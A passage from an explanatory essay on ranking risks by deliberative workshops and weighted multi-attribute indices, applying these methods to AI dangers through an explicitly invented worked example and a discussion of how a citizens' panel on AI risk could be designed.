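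| Hazard | Rank by expected deaths | Final ranking by individuals | Highest and lowest group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 2 | 5 | 1 and 6 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Hurricanes | 4 (tied) | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Tornadoes | 4 (tied) | 4 | 4 and 6 |
| Anthrax attack | 6 | 9 | 9 and 10 |
| Terrorist bombing | 7 | 6 | 5 and 7 |
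| Toxic chemical accident | 8 | 7 | 5 and 8 |
| Oil spill | 9 | 8 | 7 and 8 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 10 | 10 | 9 and 10 |

The final ranking followed expected deaths fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Its departures from that order did not favor the most frightening hazards. Participants ranked nuclear terrorism and anthrax three places lower than a ranking by expected deaths would, although both seem close to the classic picture of dread risk.

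Participants did care about large disasters, naming the greatest number of deaths in one event as one of the three most important attributes, along with yearly deaths and severe injuries. They cared least about delayed effects, poor scientific understanding and uncertainty, which resemble the characteristics of unknown risk. This fits the argument that newness and ignorance are reasons to investigate a danger rather than to think it worse.

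Lundberg and Willis also looked for the availability heuristic. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops, and Santa Monica has far more reason than Pittsburgh to worry about earthquakes. Neither the hurricane nor the location had a detectable effect on the rankings. But with only 26 people, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

In the US Department of Homeland Security's strategic review, by contrast, four of the six main drivers of risk concerned terrorism and only one concerned natural disasters. Informed citizens seem to have been less preoccupied with terrorism than the officials who act for them, although the department may have had classified evidence that the participants lacked. The department later asked for similar help. RAND (2018), a report by an American research organization, describes how its researchers identified the greatest threats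 and wrote summary sheets on them. The sheets went into a separate volume for official use only, which makes it harder for the public to check them.

### From a list of concerns to a number

Participants in these workshops arrive at an order by discussion. An analyst can also calculate one with a *multi-attribute index*, which gives each danger a score x on each attribute, multiplies it by a weight w for that attribute's importance and adds the results:

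R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Fischhoff and two colleagues proposed a general framework of this kind in 1984. They argued that defining risk is a political act, because the definition expresses somebody's view of which consequences matter. When they applied the framework to six energy technologies, the order of riskiness depended on the definition. Anyone who disputed the order could therefore look for the value judgment behind it. Lathrop and Watson had a similar aim in *Decision Analysis for the Evaluation of Risk in Nuclear Waste Management*, which bases its indices on preferences that the researchers elicited from groups of people.

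A ranking can include public worry as one of its attributes. The score could reflect how much people worry now or how much they would worry if they shared the best available knowledge, a choice raised in Fischhoff's guide. Scoring present worry penalizes technologies for baseless fears and favors those that have escaped notice. Informed worry avoids those errors, but someone has to find out what informed people would feel, which is the purpose of the workshops. An analyst might record both figures.

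Someone still has to decide whose weights an index should use. Lathrop points out that such methods break a hard question into simpler ones without answering them. He also doubts that fairness belongs in an index at all, since people may need to bargain over it through politics. An index can show residents how heavily an analyst weighted their lack of consent, but that does not replace getting their consent.

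Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, considers public concern separately from the danger to any one person. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* sets out how it makes decisions. Brightmine's *R2P2*, a summary for employers, explains that hazards cause both *individual concerns* and *societal concerns*. An event that causes societal concern can undermine confidence in the institutions that protect people, however unlikely the event was. On this view, a regulator can consider lost confidence as a consequence without exaggerating the probability of an accident. HSE also lists public concern among the things that can prompt a review of legislation.

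The Medicare breach shows how this could apply to AI. Its direct effects were minor, but Australians might reasonably trust the government less with their medical records afterward. A planner could record that loss of trust separately from the harm to patients. But different groups' concerns commonly conflict, which is why HSE's *Taking Account of Societal Concerns about Risk* describes the task as "often thankless".

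### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A planner scores three AI dangers from 0 to 100 on expected harm, catastrophic potential, and unfair or involuntary exposure. The last two columns give each danger's total under two sets of weights, with the weights listed in the same order as the attributes.

| Danger | Expected harm | Catastrophic potential | Unfair or involuntary exposure | Total (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Total (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
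|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | 40 | 100 | 90 | 62 | 68 |
| AI fraud | 90 | 5 | 60 | 67 | 58.5 |
| Companion-chatbot harm | 60 | 5 | 70 | 51 | 45.5 |

Fraud leads under the first set of weights, and biological attack leads under the second. If the weight on exposure stays at 0.2 and the weight on catastrophic potential is c, expected harm gets the remaining 0.8 − c. Biological attack then scores 50 + 60c and fraud scores 84 − 85c, so biological attack leads when c is above 34/145, or about 0.23.

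With this *sensitivity check*, the planner can see where the disagreement lies. Two people could accept every score in the table and still disagree about which danger comes first, because one would set c at 0.2 and the other at 0.3. They should discuss how much weight catastrophic potential deserves instead of arguing about fraud statistics. Going from the bottom to the top of that scale counts as much as 33 points of expected harm if c is 0.2, and 60 points if c is 0.3. A panel can discuss that choice more sensibly than a bare decimal, provided it knows what 0 and 100 stand for.

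The check also shows that no set of weights puts companion chatbots first. They would rank above fraud only if exposure weighed more than three times as much as expected harm, and biological attack would then rank above both. Chatbots may still deserve testing.

Varying only the weights would give false confidence in the ranking, because the scores are uncertain too. Suppose the planner uses the second set of weights but halves the expected harm of a biological attack from 40 to 20. The attack's total falls to 58, just below fraud's. Under the first set, raising the attack's expected harm from 40 to 49 puts it ahead of fraud. If the scale is proportional to harm, these changes are far smaller than the uncertainty about how likely such an attack is.

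The table may also count the same deaths twice, because expected harm should already include those from a catastrophic attack. If the planner moves all of its weight to expected harm, fraud scores 84, chatbots 62 and biological attack 50. Biological attack's first place in this example therefore depends on the attribute that is hardest to justify.

### Designing a panel on AI

Nobody appears to have used the Carnegie Mellon method to rank AI risk domains, and no citizens' assembly or deliberative poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have ranked them. The polls show what people think of AI dangers with little or no preparation, and the Delphi study shows what specialists think after reading one another's answers and revising their own. A citizens' panel would add the views of members of the public who have learned about the dangers, but its organizers would have to make several difficult choices.

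The list of attributes limits what participants can weigh. The attributes on the homeland security sheets included deaths, injuries, economic losses and control, but not who would suffer most, so participants who cared about unfair distribution had to raise it themselves. For AI, the sheets should at least cover who would be harmed, who benefits and whether those exposed agreed to the risk. Overlapping attributes, by contrast, let one fact count several times. Organizers could ask participants what each attribute adds once they know the others, and merge those that add nothing.

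The wording of the sheets matters as well. *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks* (2024) describes an experiment in which some of the 800 participants read instructions that drew attention to one hazard before they rated several. If instructions can bias ratings, four pages of description could too. A sheet might say that an AI-assisted pandemic could kill millions, or that there is a 99.9% chance of no such pandemic this year, and both could be true. *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck, 2000) describes a plan to test how rankings change when participants see plain descriptions, tables of numbers for unnamed risks, both together, or full sheets. Organizers of an AI panel could run the same test. They could also have specialists who disagree about a danger write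 its sheet together.

Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck found that good sheets take a lot of work. AI also changes much faster than hurricanes do. A sheet on AI agents from early 2026 would have missed the breaches that summer. Companies hold much of the evidence, so an organizer would need to get their cooperation without letting them write the text.

Who takes part also matters. Most of the homeland security participants answered online advertisements, and no one over 40 with only a high school education applied. An AI panel that relied on volunteers might attract enthusiasts and people who are already alarmed. Random selection would help, but a group small enough for discussion can still be unrepresentative by chance. Since American liberals and conservatives now differ on whether AI could end humanity, organizers should run several panels and see whether they reach the same result.

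They should also publish more than an average ranking. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck argue that decision makers need a "thick description", which shows where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble. A list of ranks also doesn't show how far apart the risks are, since the first may be slightly worse than the second or a hundred times worse. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how homeland security officials looked for agreement on which threats stood out from the rest, and a planner may not need a more detailed ranking.

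### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

The method depends on experts having reliable information to put on the sheets. Morgan and colleagues found that, for a set of high-variance risks, the risk managers agreed less and their holistic and calculated rankings matched less well. Agreement was also low on nuclear terrorism, which had the widest range of estimates of the ten hazards. One group ranked it first and another sixth, and the individual rankings were spread out with no clear peak.

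That disagreement was largely about facts. Some participants argued that only a government had ever used nuclear weapons, and only in war, so an attack by terrorists was unlikely. Others argued that weapons have kept advancing throughout history and that such an attack was inevitable in the long run. Nothing on the sheets could settle the matter. A panel on AI-assisted pandemics or loss of control would probably have the same argument, and its final ranking would mix the participants' values with their guesses about probability, which the method is supposed to prevent.

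Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, prefers simple models that use numbers throughout, with managers reviewing the results. Rankings built from labels such as "low" and "high" can contradict the numbers behind them. For example, suppose "high" means a probability above 1% or a toll above 1,000 deaths. A danger with a 0.9% chance of killing 900 people is rated low on both measures, while one with a 1.1% chance of killing ten is rated high on probability, yet the first has about 74 times the expected deaths. Using numbers throughout avoids this mistake, but some probabilities may still be unknown, and a manager's review could bring dread back into the ranking without anyone noticing.

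For AI, it would be better to give the panel probabilities than to ask it to guess them. Organizers could present several for an AI-assisted pandemic, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, and ask participants to rank the dangers under each. If the pandemic comes first in all three rankings, the planner can put it first without knowing which probability is right. If it comes first only at 1 in 100, participants have said what they value, and specialists have to find out whether the danger is that likely.
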